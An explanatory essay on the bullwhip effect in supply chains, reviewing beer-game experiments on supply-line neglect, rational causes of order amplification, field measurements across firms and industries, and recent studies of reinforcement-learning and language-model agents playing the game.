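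Professional experience doesn't seem to help much either. Turner and colleagues analysed 44 teams from ten years of classes. Thirty-eight came from a ranch-management institute, where most players were professionals in farming and conservation who were used to waiting years for results. The other six came from a mostly undergraduate university course. The two groups' costs didn't differ significantly, and costs across all 44 teams averaged more than 23 times Sterman's benchmark.

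The undergraduates' teams cut their orders more sharply once their stock had recovered. Turner and colleagues suggest that the older players stuck with heavy ordering because it had got them out of backlog. That is possible, but there were only six teams, and the groups differed in more than age. They also write that players blame others, but the records they analysed contain only orders, stock and costs.

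People do learn to allow for delays in some settings. Sterman gives the example of a shower at home, where most people know how far to turn the tap and how long to wait. The water responds within seconds, and it is obvious who set the tap. In business, the results of a decision may take so long to appear that the manager who made it has already left the job. Beer-game players see their results the same day, but those results also depend on what three other people ordered.

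## Does the error persist when demand is known and the other players are machines?

Sterman's players had an excuse for ordering too much, because customer demand doubled in week 5 without warning and only the retailer could see it. A careful manager might also order more than she had just sold, since demand could stay high. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997) used this kind of reasoning in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* to develop a rival explanation of the bullwhip effect. They showed that even managers who make no mistakes will amplify orders if their circumstances reward it.

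If players misjudge delays, a firm can train them or take the ordering away from them, but if they are responding sensibly to bad arrangements, it has to change the arrangements. Lee and colleagues had played the game themselves and agreed that players lose track of beer on order, but they thought sensible forecasting might also be producing some of the swings. Other researchers have since tested this by removing the sensible reasons for the swings from the game and checking whether the swings go away.

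### Why a sensible manager might amplify orders

Lee and colleagues start with a retailer whose past sales don't help her forecast future ones. Her supplier never runs out and always takes the same time to deliver, placing an order costs nothing, and prices never change. Her best policy is an order-up-to rule with a fixed target, so her orders vary exactly as much as her sales do. If any one of these conditions fails, her best policy can make her orders more variable than her sales.

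Suppose that busy weeks tend to come in runs. Lee and colleagues write this as

demand this week = constant + rho × demand last week + random shock,

with rho between 0 and 1. A retailer who knows this should order

order = latest sales + K × (latest sales − sales the week before), where K = rho × (1 − rho^(L+1)) / (1 − rho)

and L is the number of weeks she waits for a delivery. The first term replaces what she sold. The second raises or lowers her target, because her forecast for the whole waiting time has changed. With a rho of 0.5 and a four-week wait, K is about 0.97, so when sales rise by 4 cases her order rises by nearly 8. Working through the variances, her orders are 2.9 times as variable as her sales. Even with no wait, they would be 1.75 times as variable. She has counted every case in her supply line and has still sent her supplier an exaggerated picture of demand. (The model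 lets her return surplus stock for free, which Lee and colleagues think matters little if the shocks are small compared with average sales.)

Shortages give buyers a different reason to exaggerate their orders. Suppose a supplier has 80 cases and two shops need 50 each. If the supplier divides the beer in proportion to orders, and both shops order what they need, each gets 40. A shop that orders 75 while the other orders 50 gets 48. If both order 75, each gets 40 again, but the supplier now has orders for 150 cases when the shops need 100. When beer is plentiful, the shops order only what they need, so orders swing more than sales. Lee and colleagues call this the rationing game. They mention that General Motors allocated scarce products according to dealers' past sales, which removes the reward for an inflated order.

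Many firms also save up their orders because each one costs money to place or ship. Five shops that each sell exactly 4 cases a day might order 20 cases every fifth day. If they all order on Monday, their supplier gets orders for 100 cases that day and none for the rest of the week. If each orders on a different day, the supplier gets orders for 20 cases every day. Lee and colleagues report that some manufacturers receive more than 70% of a month's orders in its last week.

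The last of their four causes is a changing price. In one example, a retailer restocks to 100 units when the price is low, then buys nothing until her stock drops below 30. Her customers may be buying steadily the whole time.

The rules of the beer game exclude factory shortages, rival buyers, ordering charges and price changes as causes of unstable orders. The only operational cause left in Sterman's version is forecasting, because his players don't know how much customers will buy.

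### Random demand from a known range

Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, removed the forecasting problem by telling players how customer demand was generated. Each week, customers bought a random number of cases from 0 to 8, with every number equally likely and each week independent of the others. The experimenters explained this and left it written in large letters on the board. A run of busy weeks was therefore only luck and gave players no reason to raise a target.

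The players were 44 business undergraduates in eleven teams. They played on computers, which avoided the bookkeeping errors that had spoiled many of Sterman's games. The game lasted 48 simulated weeks, but the experimenters didn't tell the players when it would end. Each player earned $5 plus up to $20, depending on how their team's costs compared with those of other teams.

Orders still became more variable from one stage to the next in 27 of 33 cases (82%). Croson and Donohue estimated how each player's orders responded to stock and to the supply line. On average, players ordered about 0.24 cases more for each case less in stock, but only 0.03 cases less for each additional case on order. Under a full order-up-to rule, both numbers would be 1. All 44 players gave the supply line less weight than their stock, and this neglect was, if anything, worse than in Sterman's games.

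A second group of 44 students played the same game with a bar chart on the screen that showed the current stock or backlog of all four stages. The table compares the average variance of orders in the two groups:

| | Own stock only | Everyone's stock | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 10.73 | 10.13 | −6% |
| Wholesaler | 18.56 | 16.98 | −9% |
| Distributor | 47.83 | 23.18 | −52% |
| Factory | 57.95 | 36.37 | −37% |

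The chart helped the distributors and factories much more than the retailers and wholesalers. Even with it, 42 of the 44 people underweighted their supply line, and orders still grew more variable in 69% of cases. Croson and Donohue think that upstream players used the chart to anticipate problems. A distributor who can see that the wholesaler is running out can expect a large order before the slip arrives, and is less likely to mistake it for a rise in demand.

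The size of the overall improvement is uncertain. The reported p-value of 0.028 is consistent with a test for a decrease only, and a test for change in either direction would give about 0.055. The calculation also treats the players as independent, although the four players in a team affect one another's orders.

Croson and Donohue also ran an informal version of the game, without the chart, with 20 members of a professional association of logistics managers. They excluded one of the five teams, which had the worst result, because its distributor and factory had colluded. In the other four teams, orders became more variable in 9 of 12 cases, and 15 of the 16 players underweighted the supply line. The managers' orders varied much less than the students' did, but many of the managers already knew the game, so we can't say how much of the difference came from their work experience.

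Uncertainty could still explain these players' errors. Demand was random, so everyone needed some spare stock and had to work out how much. Upstream players also had teammates who ordered erratically, and it isn't obvious how a sensible distributor should respond to that.

### Four cases a week, announced in advance

The experiments in *Order Stability in Supply Chains* removed all chance from the game. Croson, Donohue, Elena Katok and Sterman recruited 160 people, almost all undergraduates, and put 40 in each of four versions of the game. Customers bought 4 cases every week. The experimenters announced this, showed it on every screen, and confirmed with a quiz that all the players understood it.

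In the baseline version, every stage began with no stock, no backlog, and 4 cases at each step of the delivery line. If all four players ordered 4 cases every week, nothing would change and the team would pay $0.

None of the ten teams stayed close to this. Even after the researchers set aside two extreme teams, the average factory's largest order was 215 cases, and one factory ordered 500. The median team cost was $9,151. Sterman's original teams, who had faced a surprise doubling of demand, averaged $2,028. (The new games were longer, at 48 weeks, and Sterman's players had started with 12 spare cases each, which turns out to matter a great deal.)

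Several players wrote afterwards that they knew everyone should order 4. But they didn't believe their teammates knew it or would do it, so they ordered a little extra for protection. The researchers call this *coordination risk*, the risk that comes from not knowing how the others in the chain will decide.

Wanting a little spare stock is enough to disrupt this chain, even if every player counts the supply line correctly. Suppose each player wants 4 spare cases. The retailer orders 8 once. When the order reaches the wholesaler, he has 4 cases coming in and no stock, so he ends the week owing 4. He orders 12, which is 4 for normal demand, 4 for the backlog and 4 to keep as spare stock. The distributor, making the same calculation, orders 16, and the factory brews 20. If the players keep counting correctly, their orders return to 4 the following week, but if they forget what they have already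 ordered, the disturbance continues.

Each player's precaution also looks to its supplier like the bad behaviour the supplier was worried about. When no one holds any stock, the retailer can build a reserve only by pushing the wholesaler into backlog.

In the next version, the experimenters read the best ordering rule aloud to all the players together, so each player knew that the others knew it. It was an order-up-to rule with a target of 16 cases, or 12 for the factory. Players did not have to follow it.

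The table shows the medians for all four versions, excluding outliers. In the version with programmed partners, each player was the only human in the chain. In the last version, every stage began with 12 spare cases and nobody was told the rule.

| | Baseline | Rule announced | Programmed partners | Spare stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of orders (cases) | 15.7 | 5.4 | 1.7 | 3.8 |
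| Adjustment rate (alpha) | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Supply-line weight (beta) | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Cost | $9,151 | $3,396 | $47 | $1,890 |

Announcing the rule reduced the spread of orders by about two thirds, but the median beta rose only from 0.08 to 0.10. Although the rule explicitly included outstanding orders, about half the players still had a beta that the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero.

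### One person and three programmed partners

Forty people then each played with three computer-run partners. Ten were retailers, ten wholesalers, ten distributors and ten factories. They were told the rule and that the programs would follow it.

In this version, a person who ordered 4 cases every week would never see a late delivery or an unusual order. Nine of the 40 people did that for the whole game. In the other games, every disturbance began with the person, but the programs could pass it on. If a human wholesaler suddenly ordered 10 cases, the program supplying the wholesaler had no spare stock to send, so it had to order more and deliver late.

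The fairest comparison is with the retailers in the earlier versions, because they also received orders for exactly 4 cases a week. The people with programmed partners ordered more steadily than the baseline retailers, with a median standard deviation of 1.7 cases against 3.9. They were not clearly steadier than the retailers who had heard the rule but played with other people, whose median was 2.5, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.43). So the experiment gives good evidence that combining the rule with programmed partners makes people's orders steadier, but little evidence that the programs add anything to the effect of the rule.

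The median beta was 0.14, and 96% of the estimates were significantly below 1. This is probably the best evidence that supply-line neglect doesn't depend on difficult teammates or uncertain customers. But the researchers could estimate beta for only 26 people, all of whom had departed from the plan. The estimates exclude the nine perfect players because their stock never changed, so there was no evidence of how they would react to a change. The ordering rule also explained the 26 people's orders less well than it explained orders in the other versions, with a median R² of 0.29 against 0.54 in the baseline. This suggests that most people who start to deviate from the plan then neglect the supply line, while a sizeable minority never deviate.

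Many players ordered something other than 4 cases before they had seen any change in their orders, deliveries or stock. The share was 72% in the baseline, 75% with the rule announced, and 69% with programmed partners, even though players in this last version had a guarantee that the other three stages would order correctly. When these players changed their order unprompted, they deviated by 3.9 cases on average.

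Perhaps the participants didn't believe the guarantee, or perhaps they found it boring to order the same number 48 times. The experiment doesn't show why. It also can't separate the effect of playing with machines from that of playing with reliable partners, because the partners were both automated and reliable. That would require human partners who had to follow the rule, or programs that followed a bad one. The paper suggests trying programs with worse rules.

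*The behavioural causes of bullwhip effect in supply chains* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 53 studies and found only three that gave people computer-run partners, including this one. In another, by Cantor and Macdonald, people ran the distributor, but the article doesn't mention whether they knew that their partners were programs. The third is reported in *A metacognitive perspective on decision making in supply chains* (Haines, Hough and Haines, 2017). People ran the wholesaler or the distributor and knew about the computer-run partners, but nobody gave them an ordering rule. Yang and colleagues list as an open question whether people trust computer partners more than human ones.

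### Starting with spare stock

A firm usually can't guarantee how its suppliers and customers will order, but it can keep more stock. In the last version, every stage began with 12 cases, and everything else was as in the baseline. The researchers call this extra stock *coordination stock* because it protects a stage against its partners' decisions, whereas ordinary safety stock protects it against changes in demand or problems with deliveries.

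The median cost fell from $9,151 to $1,890, even though holding the reserve of 12 cases at all four stages for 48 weeks costs $1,152. A team that ordered 4 cases every week would have paid exactly that, compared with nothing in the baseline, so the extra stock saves money only for teams that can't coordinate.

The reserve did not help every team. The researchers set aside three of the ten teams as extreme, and including them raises the average cost from $2,157 to $14,101. They also point out that the result depends on the prices in the game, where a missing case costs twice as much as a spare one. A reserve of fresh fish or custom-made parts might cost more than the swings it prevents.

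The improvement also does not prove that distrust caused the swings. Whatever caused them, a reserve would help in any chain where people forget orders they have placed but not yet received, because it prevents backlogs at each stage and so keeps deliveries on time.

### What made the calmer players calmer?

If players in the improved versions had learned to count their supply lines, their betas should have risen clearly. The medians rose, to 0.24 in the version with spare stock, but none of the differences from the baseline was statistically significant. The estimates are rough and the groups small, so the tests could have missed a modest improvement, but all four medians are far below 1.

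The medians for alpha changed more. Baseline players ordered about half of any shortfall each week, while players in the other versions ordered about a quarter, a difference that matters a lot for someone who ignores the supply line.

A factory player has no stock and wants 4 spare cases, while her distributor orders 4 cases every week. Beer takes three weeks to brew, and she ignores whatever is already brewing when she orders more. If her alpha is 0.47, her stock climbs to about 6.7 cases in week 8, falls to about 2.2 in week 13, and keeps swinging by a little less each time. If her alpha is 0.24, her stock peaks at about 4.5 cases and then settles with almost no further swings. These figures assume she can order fractions of a case. She ignores the beer already brewing both times, but with the lower alpha she has ordered so little extra by the time the first of it arrives that this does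 little harm.

*Order Stability in Supply Chains* reports a similar calculation for a whole chain. With the baseline medians at every stage, the factory's orders first peak at 16 cases and the team's cost is $1,650. Lowering only alpha, from 0.47 to 0.28, cuts the peak to 10 cases and the cost to $1,332.

That is a fall of 19%, though, while the real teams' median cost fell by 63% when they heard the rule. The simulated baseline team also had far lower costs than the real teams, so a team of four median players doesn't seem to perform like a median team, perhaps because one erratic player can ruin a game. The differences in alpha are also only suggestive, with p-values between about 0.07 and 0.12. Less aggressive ordering is the best available explanation for the gains, but it is probably not a complete one.

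The researchers calculated the best alpha for each value of beta. It drops sharply as beta falls, so a forgetful player should order much more gently than an attentive one. But the players' actual alphas showed no clear relationship to their betas, which suggests that people with low betas were not deliberately ordering cautiously to compensate for their trouble keeping track.

Some of the most extreme orders came from players whose targets seem to have moved during the game. In one baseline team, the retailer never ordered more than 36 cases in a week, yet the wholesaler's orders reached 30,000. A rule with a fixed target explained less than 5% of the variation in that wholesaler's orders. A rule whose target rose with incoming orders and late deliveries explained more than 70%. About a fifth of all players fit this pattern.

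Such players were hoarding (building up stock because it seems scarce) or placing phantom orders (ordering more than they need to meet demand). Both make sense in the rationing game, where a bigger order brings a bigger share. *I'm not hoarding, I'm just stocking up before the hoarders get here* extends the constant-demand experiment to study this behaviour, and points out that it is never rational in that setting, because players don't compete for the beer and the factory's capacity is unlimited. The title comes from a wartime cartoon of a shopper with an armful of rationed cans, which Sterman recalled in *What the Beer Game can teach us about hoarding toilet paper* during the panic buying of 2020. Unlike the wholesaler who ordered 30,000 cases, the shoppers of 2020 were competing for limited stock.

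This makes the two explanations harder to separate. Lee and colleagues had noted that buyers might protect themselves against imaginary shortages as well as real ones. A habit that helps in a real shortage may carry over into a game where it only does damage.

### Is it always a mistake?

Croson and her colleagues suggest that spare stock makes people order less aggressively for the same reason that drivers brake more gently when they leave a gap behind the car ahead. A driver who follows closely has to brake hard whenever that car slows. Players with no stock are always close to an expensive backlog, so they may overreact to every small change.

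Later evidence goes against this. In *Do Managers Overreact When in Backlog?*, Oliva, Abdulla and Gonçalves (2022) estimated how players order when they have stock and when they owe beer. They found that players in backlog order less aggressively and hardly respond to its size. They call this scope neglect and attribute it to emotion overwhelming people's calculations. If they are right, spare stock may help for a simpler reason, which is that people who want a reserve already have one and don't have to disrupt their suppliers to get it.

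An earlier paper, *Behavioral Causes of Demand Amplification in Supply Chains* (Oliva and Goncalves, 2005), found that players ignored the supply line, as usual, but also limited how much they changed their orders and aimed for more stock than they needed. Given the information they had, this was a reasonable rule of thumb for keeping their own costs low, but it hurt the team by pushing costs onto the stages above them. The finding fits the earlier simulations, in which a wholesaler among average teammates did best with a very low alpha and beta. A player whose partners are programmed to follow the best rule has much less need for such caution.

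The cost of human bias also depends on which stage the person manages. *Unraveling Behavioral Ordering* used data from a laboratory experiment to separate people's biases from their reasonable responses to growing orders, then simulated what the biases cost. When the wholesaler, distributor or factory was biased, most of the extra cost fell on that same stage. When the retailer was biased, the cost was relatively higher elsewhere in the chain. Costs also grew with each additional human decision maker. A firm that could automate only one stage might therefore choose the retailer, even if the retailer's own costs looked acceptable.

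People can do well without automation if the supply chain is simple enough. Cantor and Katok (2012), in *Production smoothing in a serial supply chain*, reduced the game to a retailer and a factory, with a two-week delay between them and one week for production. The bullwhip effect disappeared in several versions of their experiment. When demand alternated predictably between 8 cases and 0, retailers smoothed their orders, especially if changing an order cost money.

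Cantor and Katok shortened the chain and the delays together, so we can't tell which helped more. Their result also doesn't necessarily mean that people had started counting their supply lines. When beer takes only a week to brew, last week's batch has usually arrived before the factory orders again, so the factory has very little outstanding beer to forget.

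## Does the pattern appear in real supply chains, and is error its cause?

The bullwhip effect got its name at Procter & Gamble. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, executives there noticed that shops sold Pampers nappies at a fairly steady rate, while distributors' orders varied much more and the company's own orders for materials varied more still. But case studies tend to feature companies that had the problem, so they don't show how common it is.

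*In Search of the Bullwhip Effect* (Cachon, Randall and Schmidt, 2007) tested for the effect in monthly US data on whole industries from 1992 to 2006. It counted an industry as amplifying if the flow of goods into it varied more than its sales. Wholesale industries amplified, but retail industries generally didn't, and neither did most manufacturing industries. Amplification was more likely in industries with little seasonal variation in demand.

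Bray and Mendelson (2012), in *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect*, repeated the search with the quarterly accounts of 4,297 US companies (4,689 in the abstract) from 1974 to 2008. Company accounts don't list orders, so Bray and Mendelson assumed that each firm took in what it sold plus any increase in its stock. By this measure, 65% of firms amplified the variability of demand. The variance of what firms took in was on average 15.8% higher than the variance of their sales, and 6.7% higher for the median firm. It averaged 19.6% higher for manufacturers and 17.8% higher for wholesalers, but 3.2% lower for retailers, so retailers slightly smoothed demand.

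Other samples give larger numbers. *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect Using Two-Echelon Data* linked US buyers with their suppliers, using companies' disclosures about their major customers, and found an average ratio of 1.90. *On empirically estimating bullwhip effects* (Yao, Duan and Huo, 2021) lists many earlier studies. In one, production of 162 car models was on average 2.2 times as variable as sales. In another, 1,200 Chinese companies had an average ratio of 1.26.

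Most of these studies compare what one firm or industry buys with what it sells. *Bullwhip Effect* (Udenio and Fransoo, 2019) distinguishes this comparison from the further claim that the distortion grows from stage to stage. The evidence for that claim is mixed. Cachon and colleagues found that manufacturing industries didn't face substantially more volatile demand than retail industries. But Sterman found that monthly growth in US output since 1950 had a standard deviation of 17.6% a year for materials, against 11.7% for consumer goods.

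### Why the measurements disagree

Bray and Mendelson found more amplification than Cachon and colleagues partly because they looked at firms instead of industries. When they pooled their firms into increasingly broad industry groups, average amplification fell from 15.8% to 5.5%, then 1.2%, and finally −1.7%. One toy maker's unexpectedly good quarter may cancel out another's bad one, but their sales all rise at Christmas. Pooled data therefore consist largely of seasonal variation, which firms tend to smooth by building up stock in advance.

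Suppose a toy maker's unexpected sales have a variance of 4 and its orders in response have a variance of 8, so it doubles the variance of every surprise. Seasonal sales add a variance of 16. If its orders follow the same seasonal pattern, its overall ratio is (8 + 16) / (4 + 16) = 1.2. If it starts stocking up in summer and cuts the seasonal variance of its orders to 9, the ratio is 17/20, or 0.85. The toy maker now appears to smooth demand, although its response to surprises hasn't changed. (This assumes that the seasonal and unexpected parts are unrelated.)

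Cachon and colleagues found that 61 of the 75 industries they studied amplified demand when seasonal variation was removed from the data, but only 39 did when it was left in. For our purposes, the figure without seasonality seems more useful, because a supplier can plan for seasonal demand, such as at Christmas, but not for a customer's sudden large order.

Adding up orders over time can also change the answer, and in either direction. Here are two invented shops:

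| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Ratio by week | Ratio by fortnight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop A: sales | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 | | |
| Shop A: orders | 4 | 16 | 8 | 20 | 8 | 1 |
| Shop B: sales | 7 | 15 | 9 | 17 | | |
| Shop B: orders | 10 | 10 | 14 | 14 | 0.24 | 4 |

Shop A's orders vary more than its sales from week to week, but its fortnightly totals match its sales exactly, so fortnightly data hide the amplification. Shop B evens out its weekly orders but exaggerates the slower rise in sales from the first fortnight to the second. Ma, Huo and Duan (2024), in *Effects of time aggregation, product aggregation, and seasonality in measuring bullwhip ratio*, give the general rule that combining data into longer periods raises the ratio if a firm amplifies the differences between those periods more than the differences within them, and lowers it in the opposite case.

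Yao and colleagues measured how much this matters at a Chinese supermarket chain. They had seven months of daily records from 71 stores for 487 fast-selling household products, such as shampoo and vinegar. Stores don't record customers who leave because a product has run out, so the researchers had to estimate the variance of demand from sales. These are the average ratios for one product at one store:

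| | Daily | Weekly | Two-weekly | Four-weekly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders compared with estimated demand | 7.70 | 1.55 | 1.09 | 0.66 |
| Deliveries compared with sales | 13.60 | 6.00 | 4.43 | 2.73 |

The results for the same stores range from amplifying demand almost eightfold to smoothing it, depending on the row and column of the table. The daily figures are probably too high for our purposes, because the stores batched their orders, ordering each product about once a week. Weekly totals remove most of the resulting unevenness, and Yao and colleagues also treat them as the best basis for estimating the effect's cost.

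When the researchers added up each product's weekly orders across all the stores, the ratio of orders to demand fell to 0.93. Pooling reduces the problem for the chain's distribution centre, which serves all the stores and so receives the steadier total. One of its managers had told the researchers that he knew about the bullwhip effect but had never worried about it, and on this measure he was right not to worry.

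### Duplicate orders in a shortage

The shortages of the early 2020s strained supply chains much more than a supermarket's ordinary year. Saricioglu, Erol Genevois and Cedolin (2025), in *Impact of COVID-19 on The Bullwhip Effect Across U.S. Industries*, found that the pandemic significantly increased amplification, by amounts that varied across industries. Zighan (2021), in *Managing the great bullwhip effects caused by COVID-19*, interviewed 41 people online and traced the swings to sudden changes in what customers bought and to firms' poor predictions.

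Seifert and Isaksson (2022) describe a more deliberate response, in which supply chain managers ordered the same supplies twice and overstocked when demand rebounded after the shutdowns. They add that economists partly blamed the bullwhip effect for shortages of products such as semiconductors.

Suppose a manufacturer needs 100 chips and doubts that any distributor can deliver them on time. It orders 100 from each of three distributors and plans to cancel the other two orders when the first delivery arrives. If ten manufacturers do this, the distributors receive orders for 3,000 chips when their customers need 1,000. If the distributors pass these orders on, the chip maker may start building capacity to meet demand that doesn't exist. When the first chips arrive, the manufacturers cancel their orders for the extra 2,000.

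All ten manufacturers keep careful track of their supply lines, because otherwise each would end up with 300 chips. Their plan would be impossible in the beer game, where each player has a single supplier and can't cancel an order.

Much of the field data would also leave out cancelled orders, because Cachon and colleagues, like Bray and Mendelson, measured the goods that firms received. Their figures could therefore understate how much suppliers' order books swing in a shortage.

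There is some direct evidence that shortages make buyers exaggerate their orders. According to Lehigh University, a study by Yao, Robert Bray, Duan and Huo used data, interviews and observation to identify the rationing game as a real cause of the bullwhip effect. Lee and colleagues had proposed it on theoretical grounds as one of four causes.

### The supply line that no one can see

Sterman doesn't think companies behave quite like his players. In *Booms, Busts, and Beer*, he writes that individual firms usually keep track of the materials they have ordered and the factories they are building. In his view, the trouble arises when many firms do this separately. Each considers itself too small to affect the market and takes today's prices as given. It may not know, or may give too little weight to, how much its competitors have ordered or are building.

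A hypothetical town is short of 100 hotel rooms, and a hotel takes 20 months to build. Every two months, a different developer notices that the hotels are full and prices are high, checks that it has nothing else under construction there, and starts a hotel with 20 rooms. After eight months, five hotels are under way, which is enough. But the existing hotels are still full, so five more developers start building before the first new hotel opens. Even if no one starts another hotel after that, the town ends up with 200 new rooms, 100 more than it needs.

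Every developer knew exactly how many rooms it had under construction and fully accounted for them, which is a supply-line weight of 1 in Sterman's ordering rule. But total construction in the town followed the visible shortage and didn't adjust for rooms already on their way, as if a single player were ordering with a weight of 0. A researcher who had only the town's totals might conclude that developers forget the rooms they have started.

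Perhaps the later developers should have guessed that others were building, but they would also have had to guess how many. If every developer assumes that its competitors will fill the gap, no one builds and the shortage continues. The constant-demand experiment had a similar coordination risk, but its players knew how many others there were and what each was supposed to order. A public list of building permits would have helped the sixth developer more than a better record of its own projects.

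So this version of the problem can occur without anyone making a bookkeeping mistake. Some developers may still misjudge the market, and Sterman's account allows for that. He cites the French economist Albert Aftalion, who in the early 1900s compared business cycles to someone in a cold room who keeps adding coal because the fire hasn't warmed it yet. Aftalion expected the person at the fireplace to learn from experience not to add too much. He thought the economy had cycles anyway, because entrepreneurs looked at current profits and not at the investments already under way.

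The hotel example would also hold if the developers were automated programs. If many firms' purchasing programs respond to the same shortage, each could count its own orders perfectly while together they order far too much. Someone who checked any one program's records would find nothing wrong. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and the field studies above didn't test it.

### How much of the pattern is error?

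A variance ratio of 2 could result from a manager forgetting what she had ordered or from her making a sensible forecast, so the ratio doesn't show why she placed an order.

The size of the effect doesn't show whether error causes it, either. With the forecasting formula of Lee and colleagues, a retailer who makes no mistakes can have orders 2.9 times as variable as her sales, which is more than the averages for US companies, linked buyers and suppliers, or car models. That figure assumes a fairly strong tendency for busy weeks to follow busy weeks, which won't be true of every product. In a simulation by Sterman, a manufacturer fully counts the goods it is already making. When customers' orders rise by 20%, the amount it starts producing each week still peaks 42% above its old level, then settles without repeated swings.

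Bray and Mendelson likewise show that a firm may do best to amplify demand if having the wrong amount of stock costs it a lot compared with changing its production. They also estimated that, leaving aside seasonal changes, about half of the amplification came from changes in demand that firms learned of less than three months ahead, while 30% came from changes they could see more than nine months ahead. That 30% doesn't fit an explanation based on managers' panicked reactions to recent orders.

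Sterman reasonably replies that repeated booms and gluts, unlike amplification itself, require someone to ignore a delay. He points to the long history of cycles in many industries and to the housing boom of the early 2000s, and doubts that competition quickly drives out firms that order badly. The cycles are real, but it is hard to draw conclusions from them about individual managers because, as in the hotel example, a whole industry can neglect its supply line even if no firm in it neglects its own.

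There is some evidence of error in companies too. Sterman cites a 1980 study by Senge, which found that US firms' expectations of delivery times for new plant and equipment lagged behind the actual times by 1.3 years. Such a firm may count everything it has ordered and still be badly wrong about when it will arrive. Yao and colleagues also found that products with more amplification tended to have more stock relative to sales and to run out more often. That looks like poor management, though products that are hard to supply might show the same pattern.

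Reductions in amplification are just as hard to interpret. Among the 492 firms with long enough records, average amplification was about a third lower after 1995 than before. The construction-equipment maker Caterpillar shared its forecasts with suppliers and promised not to change an order for three months after placing it, and its amplification of unexpected demand almost disappeared after 2000. Better information could have corrected managers' mistakes or given already sensible managers less reason to order defensively.

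To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to know what each buyer had in stock and on order when it placed a new order, and what it knew about its rivals. Company accounts don't contain this, so the evidence doesn't show how much of the pattern comes from error and how much from sensible behaviour. Sensible responses could account for amplification as large as the field averages, and hidden commitments could account for some of the cycles. People neglect the supply line so consistently in experiments that managers probably do so at work sometimes, but we don't know how much this adds.

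Whether error causes the pattern would affect how to respond to a shortage. After Superstorm Sandy in 2012, one driver joined a half-mile queue at a petrol station in New Jersey with his tank three-quarters full. If drivers like him are responding sensibly to one another, Sterman argues, a limit on purchases should shorten the queue, but if they are panicking, it may convince them that the shortage is serious and bring even more of them out to fill up.

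## What happens when AI agents run every stage?

Programs played the beer game long before chatbots existed. Sterman's benchmark came from four simulated players using the same ordering formula, and in the constant-demand experiment some people played with three programs as teammates. Outside the game, Swaminathan, Smith and Sadeh published a framework in 1998 for building supply-chain models out of software agents. Long and colleagues count it among the early work on automated supply chains.

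A person had to write the ordering rule for each of these programs. In *reinforcement learning*, a program finds its own rule by playing many simulated games and gradually favouring the orders that led to lower costs or higher profits. The deep Q-network of 2017 learned to run a single stage this way. It ordered almost perfectly when its teammates followed an order-up-to rule, and when they ordered like people, it did much better than an order-up-to rule would have done in its place.

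Learning from experience doesn't necessarily remove the swings, though. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, tested three programs in a game where customers bought a random number of cases, from 0 to 8, each week. One program followed a written rule that set a target from recent sales and subtracted both the beer in stock and the beer on its way. Its orders did not become significantly more variable upstream (p = 0.37). The other two were reinforcement learners, and their orders became significantly more variable upstream (p < 0.001 for each). Both learners also gave beer on its way less weight than beer in stock.

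The learners trained only on the simulation, so software can develop this habit without copying it from human writing. But the researchers rewarded each stage for its own profit, so ignoring part of the supply line may have benefited the stage that did it, as Oliva and Goncalves suggested for human players, even if it hurt the chain.

A language model can play without a written ordering rule or any practice at the game. It has learned from a large amount of text, so a program can describe the situation in words each week and ask it how much to order.

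### A language model at each stage

In the experiment that Long and colleagues posted in May 2026, four copies of the same model ran the four stages. Each week, every agent received a short text with its stock, backlog, latest incoming order, own last order and last delivery. In the same text, the researchers explained the costs and delays and asked the agent to keep costs low. In the basic set-up, the agents shared no information. Customers bought 4 cases a week and then 8, as in Sterman's game, and the researchers ran each model 30 times.

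The comparison group was 12 teams from Georgia Tech, with more than 100 students in total. Some teams' records stop at week 20 and others continue to week 25. The table shows both lengths.

| | Average cost, 20 weeks | Average cost, 25 weeks | Worst result, 25 weeks | Standard deviation, 25 weeks | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student teams | $3,207 | $6,239 | $14,755 | $5,598 | 90% |
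| GPT-5 mini | $2,142 | $3,927 | $8,644 | $1,772 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $2,080 | $4,026 | $8,912 | $2,103 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | $728 | $1,585 | $2,847 | $406 | 26% |

(The 25-week figures for students come from the six teams that the researchers kept. The paper gives their average as $6,739, but the individual results add up to the lower figure. One of its tables also lists the best model as Qwen2.5 3B, while the text calls it Qwen-3 4B.)

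The paper's headline result is that AI agents cut costs by up to 80% compared with the students. The figure in an earlier version was 67%, from the best set-up with Llama 4 Maverick. The 80% comes from Qwen-3 4B with a spending cap and live data on customer demand. Without either, the same model's costs were still 77% lower than the students'.

These percentages compare averages, and a few very expensive games raised the students' average. The median student team paid $1,735 over 20 weeks, which is less than the average for either GPT-5 mini or Llama 4 Maverick. A chain run by either model may therefore do no better than a typical student team, though comparing medians on both sides would be fairer. Qwen-3 4B's advantage is much clearer, because its average cost of $728 is lower than that of every student team except one, which paid $695.50.

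The researchers also left out the worst student team, which had run up $208,920 in costs over 20 weeks. Leaving it out makes the students look better and the agents' advantage look smaller.

If every player on Sterman's board simply copied each incoming order onto their own slip, the team would pay $528 over 25 weeks, by the same calculation that gave $792 over 36. The delays in the agents' game were slightly different, so this is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that Qwen-3 4B, the best of the three models, cost about three times as much as this simple rule.

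Older models did much worse. Over 20 weeks, supply chains run by GPT-4o mini had average costs of $7,093, and those run by Llama 3.3 70B averaged $11,743. Two other models, Phi-4 and a 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases. GPT-4o mini's costs were high but consistent, with a standard deviation of only 13% of the average, so low variation doesn't mean that a chain is performing well.

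### The same chain, different orders

The costs in the table vary widely, even though customer purchases, the model, the instructions and the starting stock were the same in all 30 runs. One run with GPT-5 mini cost $8,644, more than twice the average.

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question with 8 one time and 12 the next. Long and colleagues found that such differences grew as they moved up the chain, and they call this growth the *agent bullwhip*. They measure it for a given week by comparing each stage with the one directly downstream:

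agent bullwhip ratio = variance of this stage's order across runs / variance of the downstream stage's order across runs.

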